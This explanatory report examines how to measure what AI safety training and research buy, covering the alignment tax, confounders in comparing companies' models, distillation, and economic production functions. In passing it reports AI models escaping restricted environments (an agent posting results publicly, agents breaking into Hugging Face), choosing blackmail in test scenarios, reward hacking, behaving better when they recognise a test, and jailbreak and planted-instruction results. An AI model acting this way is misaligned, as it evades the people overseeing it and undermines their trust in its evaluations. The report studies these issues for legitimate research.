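Anthropic made this comparison in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the report of test results it published with the model. The fully trained model refused to run a political or commercial influence campaign. The helpful-only version tried, but fell well short of being able to run one by itself. Refusal training therefore changed the model's behaviour on this test a great deal but prevented little harm from fully automated campaigns, because the model would have failed anyway. It might still have prevented someone from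 getting useful help with part of a campaign.

The helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 did better on a test of this kind, scoring within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. If the score reflects real ability, the same refusal would prevent more harm in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5. The same amount of safety training can therefore prevent more harm in a more capable model, even when measured behaviour stays the same.

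These comparisons test models with all of their refusal training or none of it, so they can't measure the effect of adding more. But scores for both versions on coding and science benchmarks would show directly how much usefulness a leading model loses to safety training.

### The alignment tax in reasoning models

That loss is the alignment tax. Researchers have studied it most closely in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026), which calls it the safety tax, defines it as the fall in reasoning score from the same model before safety training:

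$$\text{tax} = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr)$$

Here *J* is the model's reasoning score, and *θ*₀ and *θ* are its weights before and after safety training. If the score stays the same or rises, there is no tax.

In a 2025 experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on each of two safety datasets. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the model that ended up safer also lost more general ability. The gain in safety may explain the larger loss, but with only two datasets, the cause could equally be something else about the data in one of them.

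The tax can vary widely between ordinary language models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) increased the strength of alignment in two models and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.2% to 65.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 57.0% to 54.7%. Both improved on a test of truthfulness, by about 5 and 7 points.

Part of the tax may be unwillingness to answer rather than lost ability. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examined 26 models' refusals to answer questions about culture. Models refused more often after later stages of training, but when they did answer sensitive questions, they were more accurate. Average accuracy rose from about 0.48 for base models to about 0.66 for fully trained ones, so the models had evidently kept the knowledge. Among the 17 safety-trained models with a published size, the tax did not reliably rise or fall with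 size, and the training recipe seemed to matter more.

Several 2026 papers try to reduce the safety tax by changing the data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that safety examples written by people or other models are part of the problem because they differ from what the model would write itself, so it rewrites them to be closer to the model's own output. *SAVeR²* selects training problems of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that a program can check. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses just 1,000 examples, and no reinforcement learning, to change how a model organises its reasoning. It reports strong safety across several model sizes, and the method also held up on question answering, summarising and other languages.

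Safety training can also make a model more useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that tended to forget its instructions. Training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Customers would want a model that remembers its instructions anyway, so this training is another joint cost, and an experiment that measured only lost abilities would miss the benefit. OpenAI gives no figures for the gain in either alignment or usefulness.

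### Better data, more data and bigger models

The quality of the data explains more of these gains than its quantity. Anthropic compared two datasets of about 30 million tokens each. The one showing good behaviour reduced misalignment by 7 points, and the one that also gave reasons for the behaviour reduced it by 19. Cutting both datasets to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so size doesn't explain the difference. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, about 5,000 filtered pairs helped more than 63,000 unfiltered ones. Adding more good data still helps, as it did with the filtered pairs and the constitutional documents.

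So the compute spent on safety training is a poor guide to its effect. Even 85 million tokens is about 0.015% of the text used to train each of the small *Deep Ignorance* models. Finding out which tokens to use is probably the expensive part, and much of that cost counts as safety research. Published results may also overstate how well the best recipes work. Kutasov and colleagues tried about nine versions of the extra instruction, and the 3% figure comes from the best one. Some of its lead could be luck on those tests, although the better result on the broader assessment suggests that the advice dataset's advantage is real.

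These findings are harder to apply to the largest models, because Bianchi and colleagues did not examine whether a bigger model needs more safety examples, and Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Even among small models, the results did not steadily improve or worsen with size. After the harmless further training, the role-play jailbreak succeeded 41.0% of the time on the safety-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.9% on the one with 8 billion and 86.9% on the one with 14 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model came from a different developer, and its earlier training may have mattered more than its size.

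Large models also do things that small ones can't, so training and tests may not cover the behaviour that matters. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then used that weakness to post results on a public site. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour, and the company paused access to the model while it built new tests. Training on single-turn refusal examples would probably have done little to prevent it.

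Tests also become less informative as models become familiar with them. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have read about it, but newer models may have. In September 2026, after Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that it was still hard to identify the most worrying behaviour before release. It also said that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. If so, the same amount of safety training has a different effect on each new model, and a company may need more or better training just to get the same behaviour as before.

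## Can comparing companies' models show what safety effort buys?

Companies' models get very different scores on the same safety tests. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark whose prompts change over time, Mistral Large scored 0.17 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89. The two models also differ in their pretraining data, their general ability and their developers' ideas of what a model should refuse, so the gap alone doesn't show that Anthropic spends more on safety than Mistral does, or spends its money better. Any of these differences could be a confounder, something that varies along with safety effort and distorts its apparent effect.

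### What a 20-point gap can hide

Suppose company A's model fails 10% of a set of safety tests and company B's model fails 30%. Suppose also that A's model would have failed 15% if it had received B's safety training instead of A's. Writing *F*(model, training) for the failure rate, the gap splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{F(B,b) - F(A,a)}_{30-10\,=\,20} = \underbrace{F(B,b) - F(A,b)}_{30-15\,=\,15} + \underbrace{F(A,b) - F(A,a)}_{15-10\,=\,5}$$

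The difference in safety training explains 5 of the 20 points. The other 15 would remain if both companies trained their models for safety in the same way. If A spent $40 million more than B on safety training, it paid $8 million per point, not the $2 million you would get by dividing by the whole gap.

The raw gap can also understate the effect of safety training. If A's model were much better at carrying out harmful tasks, it might have failed 35% of the tests with B's training. A's training would then have lowered the failure rate by 25 points more than B's would have, although the two models' scores differ by only 20.

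Even the 5 points don't show that spending more helped, because they reflect the quality of the training as well as its amount. A may have found a better training method at the same cost. Nobody knows the 15% figure, because neither company is going to train its rival's model, so published comparisons contain only the 10% and the 30%.

### Three comparisons between companies

The US government found one of the widest gaps between companies' models. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted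 in the material they were working on. CAISI is not neutral, since it announced the work as a contest between American and "adversary" AI, but a gap of 86 percentage points is too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 leading systems by late 2025 and found universal jailbreaks for all of them. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures protection by how long an expert needs to find one. Between two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed for biological misuse rose about fortyfold, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The testers could use a publicly known weakness against the earlier system but needed a new attack for the later one.

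UK AISI attributes the strength of a system's protections mostly to the effort and resources its developer put into building, testing and deploying them. This is the most direct official support for the idea that effort improves safety. The institute works with companies on their defences, so its staff have probably seen some of that effort. But it published no spending or staffing figures, so the second developer might have spent twice or a hundred times as much as the first. The institute also says it did not intend the report as a comparison of developers.

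OpenAI and Anthropic made a more even comparison in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. The Claude models were slightly better than OpenAI's o3 at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates in tests for scheming.

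VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's tests found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini often looked more concerning than either Claude model. A company-wide safety budget can't explain the differences among four models from the same company. OpenAI thought the reasoning models generally did best, which would make the type of model at least as important as who built it.

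### General capability

A more capable model may do better on a safety test simply because it understands the questions. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how common this was. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as maths, general knowledge and common sense, on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

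They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, where higher always means safer behaviour, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is reversed. They repeated this with training compute for the 21 models where they could find or estimate it.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
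|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
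| Biosecurity questions | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, less than the first three safety benchmarks correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capability and compute. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a capability gain as progress in safety.

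The compute column is the bigger problem for estimating what safety spending buys. A rich company can afford both more pretraining, which tends to raise its TruthfulQA score, and a bigger safety team. Safety budgets and TruthfulQA scores would then rise together even if the safety teams achieved nothing. On the biosecurity questions, the same company would tend to look worse than its poorer rivals, however good its safety team was.

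Later work has mostly found weaker links. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings in a popular contest judged by users. UK AISI compared models' scores on hard science questions with their resistance to attacks and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The rest includes the effect of developers' effort, but also every other confounder and measurement error.

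In the most careful update, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the tests themselves under uniform conditions. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the more capable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety). When they expanded the set to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, while the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from +0.08 to +0.34. Both changes could be due to chance, but this uncertainty is a problem because an analyst who wants to subtract the effect of capability needs to know how large it is.

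A safety test can also reward incompetence. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks used, gives an agent harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score among 18 models and the second-lowest score on graduate-level science questions.

Wang and colleagues also adjusted the safety rankings for capability and measured how much of the remaining variation was associated with the company that made the model. Among seven organisations with at least three models each, the share was about a third for the blackmail scenarios and more than half for jailbreaks. So companies seem to differ in something besides capability. Safety effort is a plausible part of it, but the researchers rightly say their results aren't causal, and their capability measure covers static knowledge rather than skill as an agent.

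Comparing only equally capable models would help, but it would usually mean comparing new Chinese models with older US ones, whose developers used older safety methods. CAISI estimates that the best US models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months.

### Training on another company's outputs

Developers often use distillation, which means training a "student" model on answers written by a stronger "teacher" model. If the teacher belongs to another company, the student may benefit from some of that company's safety work.

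Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a possible example. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, so refusals do not explain its lower score. The Decoder conjectures that Moonshot may have trained it mostly on Claude's outputs. Those outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. If so, a safeguard that Anthropic paid for made a competitor's model less dangerous, but someone comparing companies' budgets and scores would credit Moonshot.

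A student model trained on a teacher model's answers doesn't reliably learn the teacher's refusals. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes training a Llama model on a medical model's answers and then giving it 50 harmful medical prompts. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 33 of the prompts, the original Llama model to 23, and the student to 43. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that even distillation on ordinary, harmless tasks weakened the refusals a student already had.

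Other results are mixed. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models leaked private information in 49.7% of cases under one attack, compared with 96.5% for ordinary instruction-trained models, but the distilled models produced stereotypes about twice as often on harmless prompts. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that a student's safety depends on which teacher is used, but isn't proportional to the teacher's size or ability. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's hidden traits from data unrelated to those traits. An outsider who knew that a company had trained its model on a rival's outputs still wouldn't know whether to adjust its safety score up or down.

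### Safeguards outside the model

Some companies run misuse classifiers around their models, and a tester has to decide whether to leave them on. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI left them on for the US models, as they would be for public users. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI ran it on its own servers with no added protection. The 2025 tests seem to have used a similar arrangement. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that CAISI ran the models' weights locally, but it can't have done so for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights aren't public.

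That is a fair test for a business choosing between a US service and a Chinese model run on its own machines, but a poor test of safety training, because the US scores reflect both trained refusals and classifiers. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might have given different results. In their joint exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic instead relaxed some of the protections outside their models. UK AISI and CAISI switched these protections off altogether for the US models when they measured hacking ability for the Kimi K3 assessment.

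The cost figure has to cover the same safeguards that are running during the test. If a company's safety budget includes its classifiers but the testers turn them off, the money spent on classifiers will seem to have had no effect. If the budget covers only safety training and the classifiers stay on, the training will seem more effective than it is.

GLM-5.2's results also varied a lot by type of request. It refused most openly malicious hacking questions, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak, but none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits as an agent. None of the public attacks hijacked it, but it answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models. Z.ai would rank quite differently depending on which of these tests went into the score.

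### Different refusal policies

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) observes that researchers generally measure safety by how often a model refuses harmful questions. Newer work also gives credit for a helpful explanation. A company can raise its refusal rate by choosing a stricter policy, which costs very little to train.

In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, which kept them from stating many falsehoods but made them less useful. o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Which policy is safer depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and neither policy is evidence that a company spent more on safety.

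The way a model declines a harmful request can affect its score. In one jailbreak test, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without saying so. Claude Sonnet 4 opened with a flat refusal, and the automatic grader counted it as safe. Claude Opus 4 listed only lawful ways to screen tenants, without an explicit refusal, and the grader counted it as a failure. After reading many such cases, OpenAI concluded that most of the Claude models' apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini on this test came from grader errors, which were more common for the Claude models.

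R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, can reward a policy that involves no judgement at all. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction *π* of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} \approx 0.690$$

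Wang and colleagues found that this beat five of the 21 real models they tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

### Training towards the test

Once a test is public, developers can train on its prompts or similar ones, and the score may then improve more than the model's general behaviour, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using new prompts partly addresses this. *AIR-BENCH Live* modernised its prompts, and models did worse on average. The biggest drops were mostly among models that had already been more compliant with harmful requests. If the safest-looking companies' models had just memorised the old prompts, their scores should have fallen the most. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the new prompts may also be harder for reasons other than being unfamiliar.

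The joint evaluation had a subtler version of the problem. To test how models handle conflicting instructions, OpenAI took conversations in which its red-teamers had made particular OpenAI models fail and replayed them to Claude. That favours Claude, which may have different weaknesses that nobody searched for. But OpenAI runs this test routinely and publishes the results, so it has had the opportunity and a motive to fix its models' failures. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

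### Recognising a test

A model may also behave better because it can tell it is being tested. *Misalignment Bounty* (2025) cites work by Needham and colleagues showing that leading models can often recognise when this is happening. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, reports that agents frequently considered whether their task was an evaluation or otherwise artificial. They rarely thought it was a test of alignment specifically, which is the belief most likely to suppress bad behaviour. Some thought it was a test of ability, which might encourage them to hack more persistently.

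Suppose two models would each misbehave in 20% of real situations, but behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If the first recognises 75% of tests and the second 25%, the first will fail 5% of tests and the second 15%. The first will look three times as safe, even though both would misbehave equally often in real use. More capable models are presumably better at recognising tests, so this confounder may grow with capability.

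### Too few companies

With enough companies, an analyst could measure the six confounders described so far, from general capability to test recognition, and adjust for them statistically. A simple regression would need eight coefficients: one for each confounder, one for safety effort and an intercept. Even the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, and eight coefficients can fit nine data points closely regardless of the true relationships.

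Testing more models from each company helps less than it seems to, because safety effort is reported, if at all, only for whole companies. Wang and colleagues' largest set had 41 models but only 12 developers. Small sets also produce patterns by chance. Among their first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Someone plotting seven companies' safety budgets against their test scores could easily find a trend of that size where none exists.

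### Comparing each model with its own base version

A better design would measure how much each company's post-training improved its own base model, meaning the model as it stood after pretraining. In the two-company example, suppose A's base model fails 55% of the tests and B's fails 70%. A's training then lowers the failure rate by 45 points and B's lowers it by 40, so A's training is better by 5 points. This gives the right answer without anyone having to train a rival's model.

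The 5-point estimate holds only if B's training would also have cut the failure rate of A's base model by 40 points. B's training might instead have removed the same proportion of failures as it did for B, four sevenths. A's model would then have had a failure rate of 23.6% with B's training, and the difference in training would be worth 13.6 points. The scores alone don't show which assumption is right.

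A "safe" result from a base model may also mean only that it didn't follow the request. And post-training affects much more than safety, so the differences between a base model and its chat model can't all be credited to safety spending. For example, Ren and colleagues tested 27 base models and their chat models, and found that the chat models' confidence matched their accuracy less well, with a calibration error 11.5% higher on average.

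Public data allow this comparison for some open-weight developers, but not for the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which don't release the base versions. Data on safety costs are also missing, and even IBM's figure for post-training doesn't separate out safety. For open models, researchers could apply one developer's published safety recipe to another's base model, which would turn the comparison into an experiment and reveal the missing 15% directly.

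### Following one company's releases

Comparing a company's new model with its previous one removes many differences between companies, such as their attitudes to risk. The analyst still has to measure whatever else affecting the score changed between the two releases, or assume that nothing did. That assumption is hard to defend because a new release usually combines more capability, new data and revised refusal rules. OpenAI, for instance, credits GPT-5's better handling of misuse partly to a new safety training technique, but GPT-5 also differed from its predecessors in many other ways.

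Comparing models from the same company does help show how much capability affects safety. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in everyday lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher on capability than Gemini 3 Flash but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. The models in each pair differ in size as well as age, so they aren't simply older and newer versions of the same model. Still, the results suggest that if a later model from either company is much better at avoiding harm on this test, greater capability is unlikely to be the main reason.

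Most of the scores for such a study are public, since companies publish test results with each release, but data on the safety effort behind each model is missing. Anthropic's safety figure, 6% of R&D compute, covers only one week, so it doesn't show whether the share rose or fell between two versions of Claude.

### Difference-in-differences

Economists often study a new policy by comparing the people it affected with similar people it didn't. Here, company A would change its safety practice on a known date and company B would not:

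$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}) - (B_{\text{before}} - B_{\text{after}})$$

If A's failure rate falls from 25% to 10% and B's from 36% to 30%, the estimated effect is 15 − 6 = 9 percentage points. Subtracting B's improvement is supposed to remove the effect of anything that made all models safer over the period, such as better methods that everyone had read about.

The main assumption is that without the change, A's failure rate would have fallen by as much as B's did. Failure rates from several earlier releases by both companies would show whether the two had been moving in parallel. The comparison also assumes that A's change didn't affect B, which could be false if B used distillation, training on answers from A's improved model. If 4 of the 6 points by which B's rate fell came from that training, the true effect of A's change was 13 points.

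Suitable events are hard to find. The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team may have had little effect on how the next ChatGPT model handled harmful requests, since the team worked on future systems. OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring rules apply to models under development and wouldn't necessarily change how a released model scores. Anthropic's move to training that explains the reasons for good behaviour is a better candidate, but the company changed other things at about the same time. Rerunning tests on older models is also difficult, because companies can alter or withdraw them.

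When only one company makes the change, there is no good way to rule out luck. A common check is to pretend that each of the other companies made the change instead, and see whether the real one still stands out. With nine companies, the real one would show the largest improvement by chance one time in nine, or about 11% of the time, so even ranking first would not meet the usual 5% standard of significance.

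Comparing types of request might work better than comparing companies. UK AISI found some systems much better defended against biological misuse than against other misuse, partly because companies apply some safeguards only to biology. Researchers could measure how long a jailbreak takes in biology and in another area, before and after a company adds a biology classifier. Because both areas would be tested on the same models, capability, distillation and much of the refusal policy would cancel out. Researchers would have to assume that defenses in the two areas would otherwise have improved similarly, and that the company hadn't moved red-teamers from one area to the other. UK AISI hasn't published the before-and-after times, but it may well have them. This would measure the effect of a safeguard, not of safety training, and the company would still have to disclose what the classifier cost.

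## Can the returns to safety research be estimated with a production function?

A year of safety research may keep protecting models long after a company has spent the money, and neither dose-response experiments nor comparisons between companies' models can measure its value. Economists have the same difficulty with ordinary R&D, and they usually use a production function, an equation that relates an activity's inputs to its output. Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, examined what this tool can and can't do for research.

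The main alternative was the case study, which follows one invention and its consequences. Griliches thought economists learned a lot from case studies, but the studies were expensive and tended to cover prominent successes. A production function estimates the average return on all research, including failed projects, without tracing the history of each invention.

### A stock of safety knowledge

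Griliches treated past research as a stock of knowledge that raises output alongside labour and machines. In a simple version,

$$Y = D\,X^{\alpha}K^{\gamma}e^{\lambda t+u}$$

*Y* is output, *X* combines labour and physical capital, and *K* is the knowledge stock. *D* is a constant, *λt* is a steady trend from other influences, and *u* is random variation. The exponents *α* and *γ* are elasticities, which give the percentage change in output that follows a 1% change in an input. A *γ* of 0.1 means that 1% more knowledge raises output by about 0.1%.

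Griliches built the stock by giving each past year's research its own weight. A common simplification is to assume that knowledge loses a fixed fraction of its value every year:

$$K(t) = (1-d)\,K(t-1) + R(t-1)$$

Here *K*(*t*) is the stock at the start of year *t*, *R*(*t* − 1) is the company's research spending in the previous year, and *d* is the fraction of the old stock that became useless during that year. Safety knowledge can become useless when attackers find a way around a defence or companies change how they build models.

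Suppose a company starts with a stock worth $100 million, loses 20% of it a year, and spends $40 million, $60 million and $120 million on safety research over three years.

| Year | Stock at start | Lost | Spent | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $20 million | $40 million | $120 million |
| 2 | $120 million | $24 million | $60 million | $156 million |
| 3 | $156 million | $31 million | $120 million | $245 million |

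Annual spending tripled between the first year and the third, but the stock only doubled between the end of the first year and the end of the third.

For safety, the output of interest is a reduction in hazard, such as the expected number of serious incidents a year. A simple assumption is

$$H = A\,K^{-b}$$

where *H* is the hazard, *b* measures how strongly knowledge reduces it, and *A* covers everything else that affects the danger, including how capable the models are and how many people use them. If *b* is 0.3, doubling *K* multiplies the hazard by 2^−0.3, or 0.81, a fall of about 19%. Ten expected incidents a year would become 8.1, then 6.6 after another doubling, and 5.4 after a third. Halving the hazard takes about ten times as much knowledge. If more capable models double *A*, the company needs ten times its old stock just to keep the hazard where it was.

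A company would need the real value of *b* rather than an invented one. Doubling the stock cuts hazard by only 7% if *b* is 0.1, but by 29% if *b* is 0.5.

### Can compute replace researchers?

A stock measured in dollars ignores how the company divided its money between researchers and compute. The Cobb-Douglas form, the commonest production function, multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. Kwa (2026) uses a version based on an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety:

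$$\text{research output} = L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

where *L* is labour and *C* is compute. The estimate is for AI R&D as a whole, and the exponents for safety research could be quite different. With these exponents, doubling compute while keeping the same staff raises output by 37%. A company that lost half its researchers could make up for it with 2.3 times as much compute.

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form lets an analyst choose how easily one input replaces the other:

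$$\text{research output} = \left[0.55\,L^{\rho} + 0.45\,C^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is close to zero for inputs that are useless without each other, such as left and right shoes, and high for inputs that easily replace each other, such as butter and margarine. A Cobb-Douglas production function has a *σ* of 1. The table shows how much output grows when a company adds compute but no researchers.

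| Compute multiplied by | Poor substitutes (*σ* = 0.5) | Cobb-Douglas (*σ* = 1) | Good substitutes (*σ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 25.5 |

The three versions hardly differ when compute doubles, which helps explain why Griliches thought economists would struggle to use production data to tell functional forms apart. They differ enormously when compute grows a hundredfold. A rule that gave safety researchers a minimum share of a company's compute could therefore be very productive, or it could give a small team far more chips than it had ideas for using.

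Kwa used both forms to interpret a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI sped up nothing else. Under Cobb-Douglas, each researcher would then be √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. R&D also depends on compute, so as a whole it would be only 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. The CES form gives nearly the same answer for a wide range of *σ*. But if AI writes longer code to do the same job, each researcher's productivity could be closer to double. Kwa notes that others at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

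### Why the data can't give an estimate

Griliches estimated that about half of all reported R&D went into areas where nobody could measure its direct contribution. For example, statisticians measured a hospital's output in patient days, so a better cure that shortened stays could register as a decline in output. Safety research has a similar problem, because a prevented cyberattack leaves no record, and better monitoring can raise the number of incidents a company finds. Benchmark scores are available, but they also depend on capability and refusal policy.

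The value of research is even harder to measure when the research is given away. In an example from Griliches, a new colour film raises the photographic industry's measured productivity by 250% if a private inventor patents it and charges a monopoly price. If NASA, the US space agency, invents the same film and licenses it freely, measured productivity doesn't rise at all, because customers benefit through a low price that isn't captured in the statistics. Similarly, when a company publishes a safety method that its rivals adopt, the benefit doesn't appear in the company's own accounts.

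Another problem is that companies may spend more on safety because they see more danger. Suppose the true *b* is 0.3, and a company doubles its safety knowledge every time *A* doubles. Each time, the hazard is multiplied by 2 × 0.81 = 1.62. An analyst who looked only at knowledge and hazard would conclude that doubling safety knowledge raises hazard by 62%, although hazard would have doubled without the extra knowledge. OpenAI's stricter monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face is the kind of spending that would produce this error.

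Delays make it hard to match spending with its effects. Griliches expected commercial research to have its largest effect three to five years after the spending, with little private benefit left after about ten. Some safety work, such as collecting refusal examples, probably improves safety within months. Research on controlling future systems may take years to matter, if it ever does. When budgets rise steadily, each year's spending looks much like the last, so the data can't show which year's research lowered the hazard.

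Knowledge also spreads between companies. Suppose a company's own stock of knowledge reduces its hazard with an exponent of 0.1, and the industry's shared pool reduces it with an exponent of 0.2. A small company that doubles its own stock cuts its hazard by about 7%. If every company doubles its stock, the pool doubles too, and each company's hazard falls by 19%. Comparing companies with different stocks would reveal only the 7% effect, because they all draw on the same pool.

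Double counting is another risk. Safety researchers' salaries appear in both a company's total labour costs and its research spending, and Griliches wanted statisticians to remove research staff and expenses from the ordinary inputs where possible. For AI the bigger difficulty is that a training run can make a model both more honest and more capable, which adds to *K* but may also raise *A*. If better behaviour cuts the hazard by 10% and greater ability raises it by 10%, the run will seem to have had almost no effect.

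Even good measurements would be too few to estimate a production function. A 1975 study by the consultancy Chase Econometrics found that NASA's R&D returned around 40% a year, more than twice as much as other R&D. Griliches showed that small changes to the study's methods substantially changed the result. NASA's research budget rose until the mid-1960s and then fell, which gave economists "at best, only two observations, one up and one down". Safety spending at the leading AI companies has probably only risen so far.

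Economists have standard remedies for some of these problems, but most need data that nobody has for AI safety.

| Remedy | What it needs | What is missing for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Use input prices to find changes in spending that had nothing to do with risk | Separate prices for safety research and other inputs | Safety and capability teams hire similar people and use the same chips, so their costs move together |
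| Follow each company over time, so that lasting differences between companies cancel out | Many periods of spending and hazard at many companies | Anthropic has published a safety share for one week |
| Use a company's market value as a sign of its expected output | A market value that reflects the output being studied | A share price reflects expected profit, and much of the harm avoided would have fallen on other people |
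| Weight rivals' research by how close their technology is | Patent citations or detailed research categories | Companies keep many of their methods secret |

Griliches could draw on his earlier study of 883 large American companies over nine years. Even in that study, he did not try to estimate the delays and could measure only the companies' private returns.

### Gan's model of a compute budget

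An economist can assume a return to safety research, instead of estimating it, and work out what follows. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) does this for one AI company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers the period from when AI can automate coding until it outperforms top human experts. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI during that period.

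Gan's hazard falls in proportion to e^−*S*, where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Unlike the stock in the earlier example, it does not depreciate in the main version of the model. Each month it grows by

$$0.086 \times \left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right)$$

where *s* is the share of compute that goes to safety research. With a 5% share, knowledge halves the hazard about every eight months, compared with what it would be at the same level of capability without the extra knowledge. Tripling the share shortens this to about six months.

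| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | Example by the AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, or 25% in a lower case | The same example |
| Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at the start | 40%, or 10% in the lower case | Gan's reading of the group's judgement about a stricter safety regime |
| Starting split of compute | 50% capability, 5% safety, 45% customers | Assumed, with Anthropic's figures for comparison |
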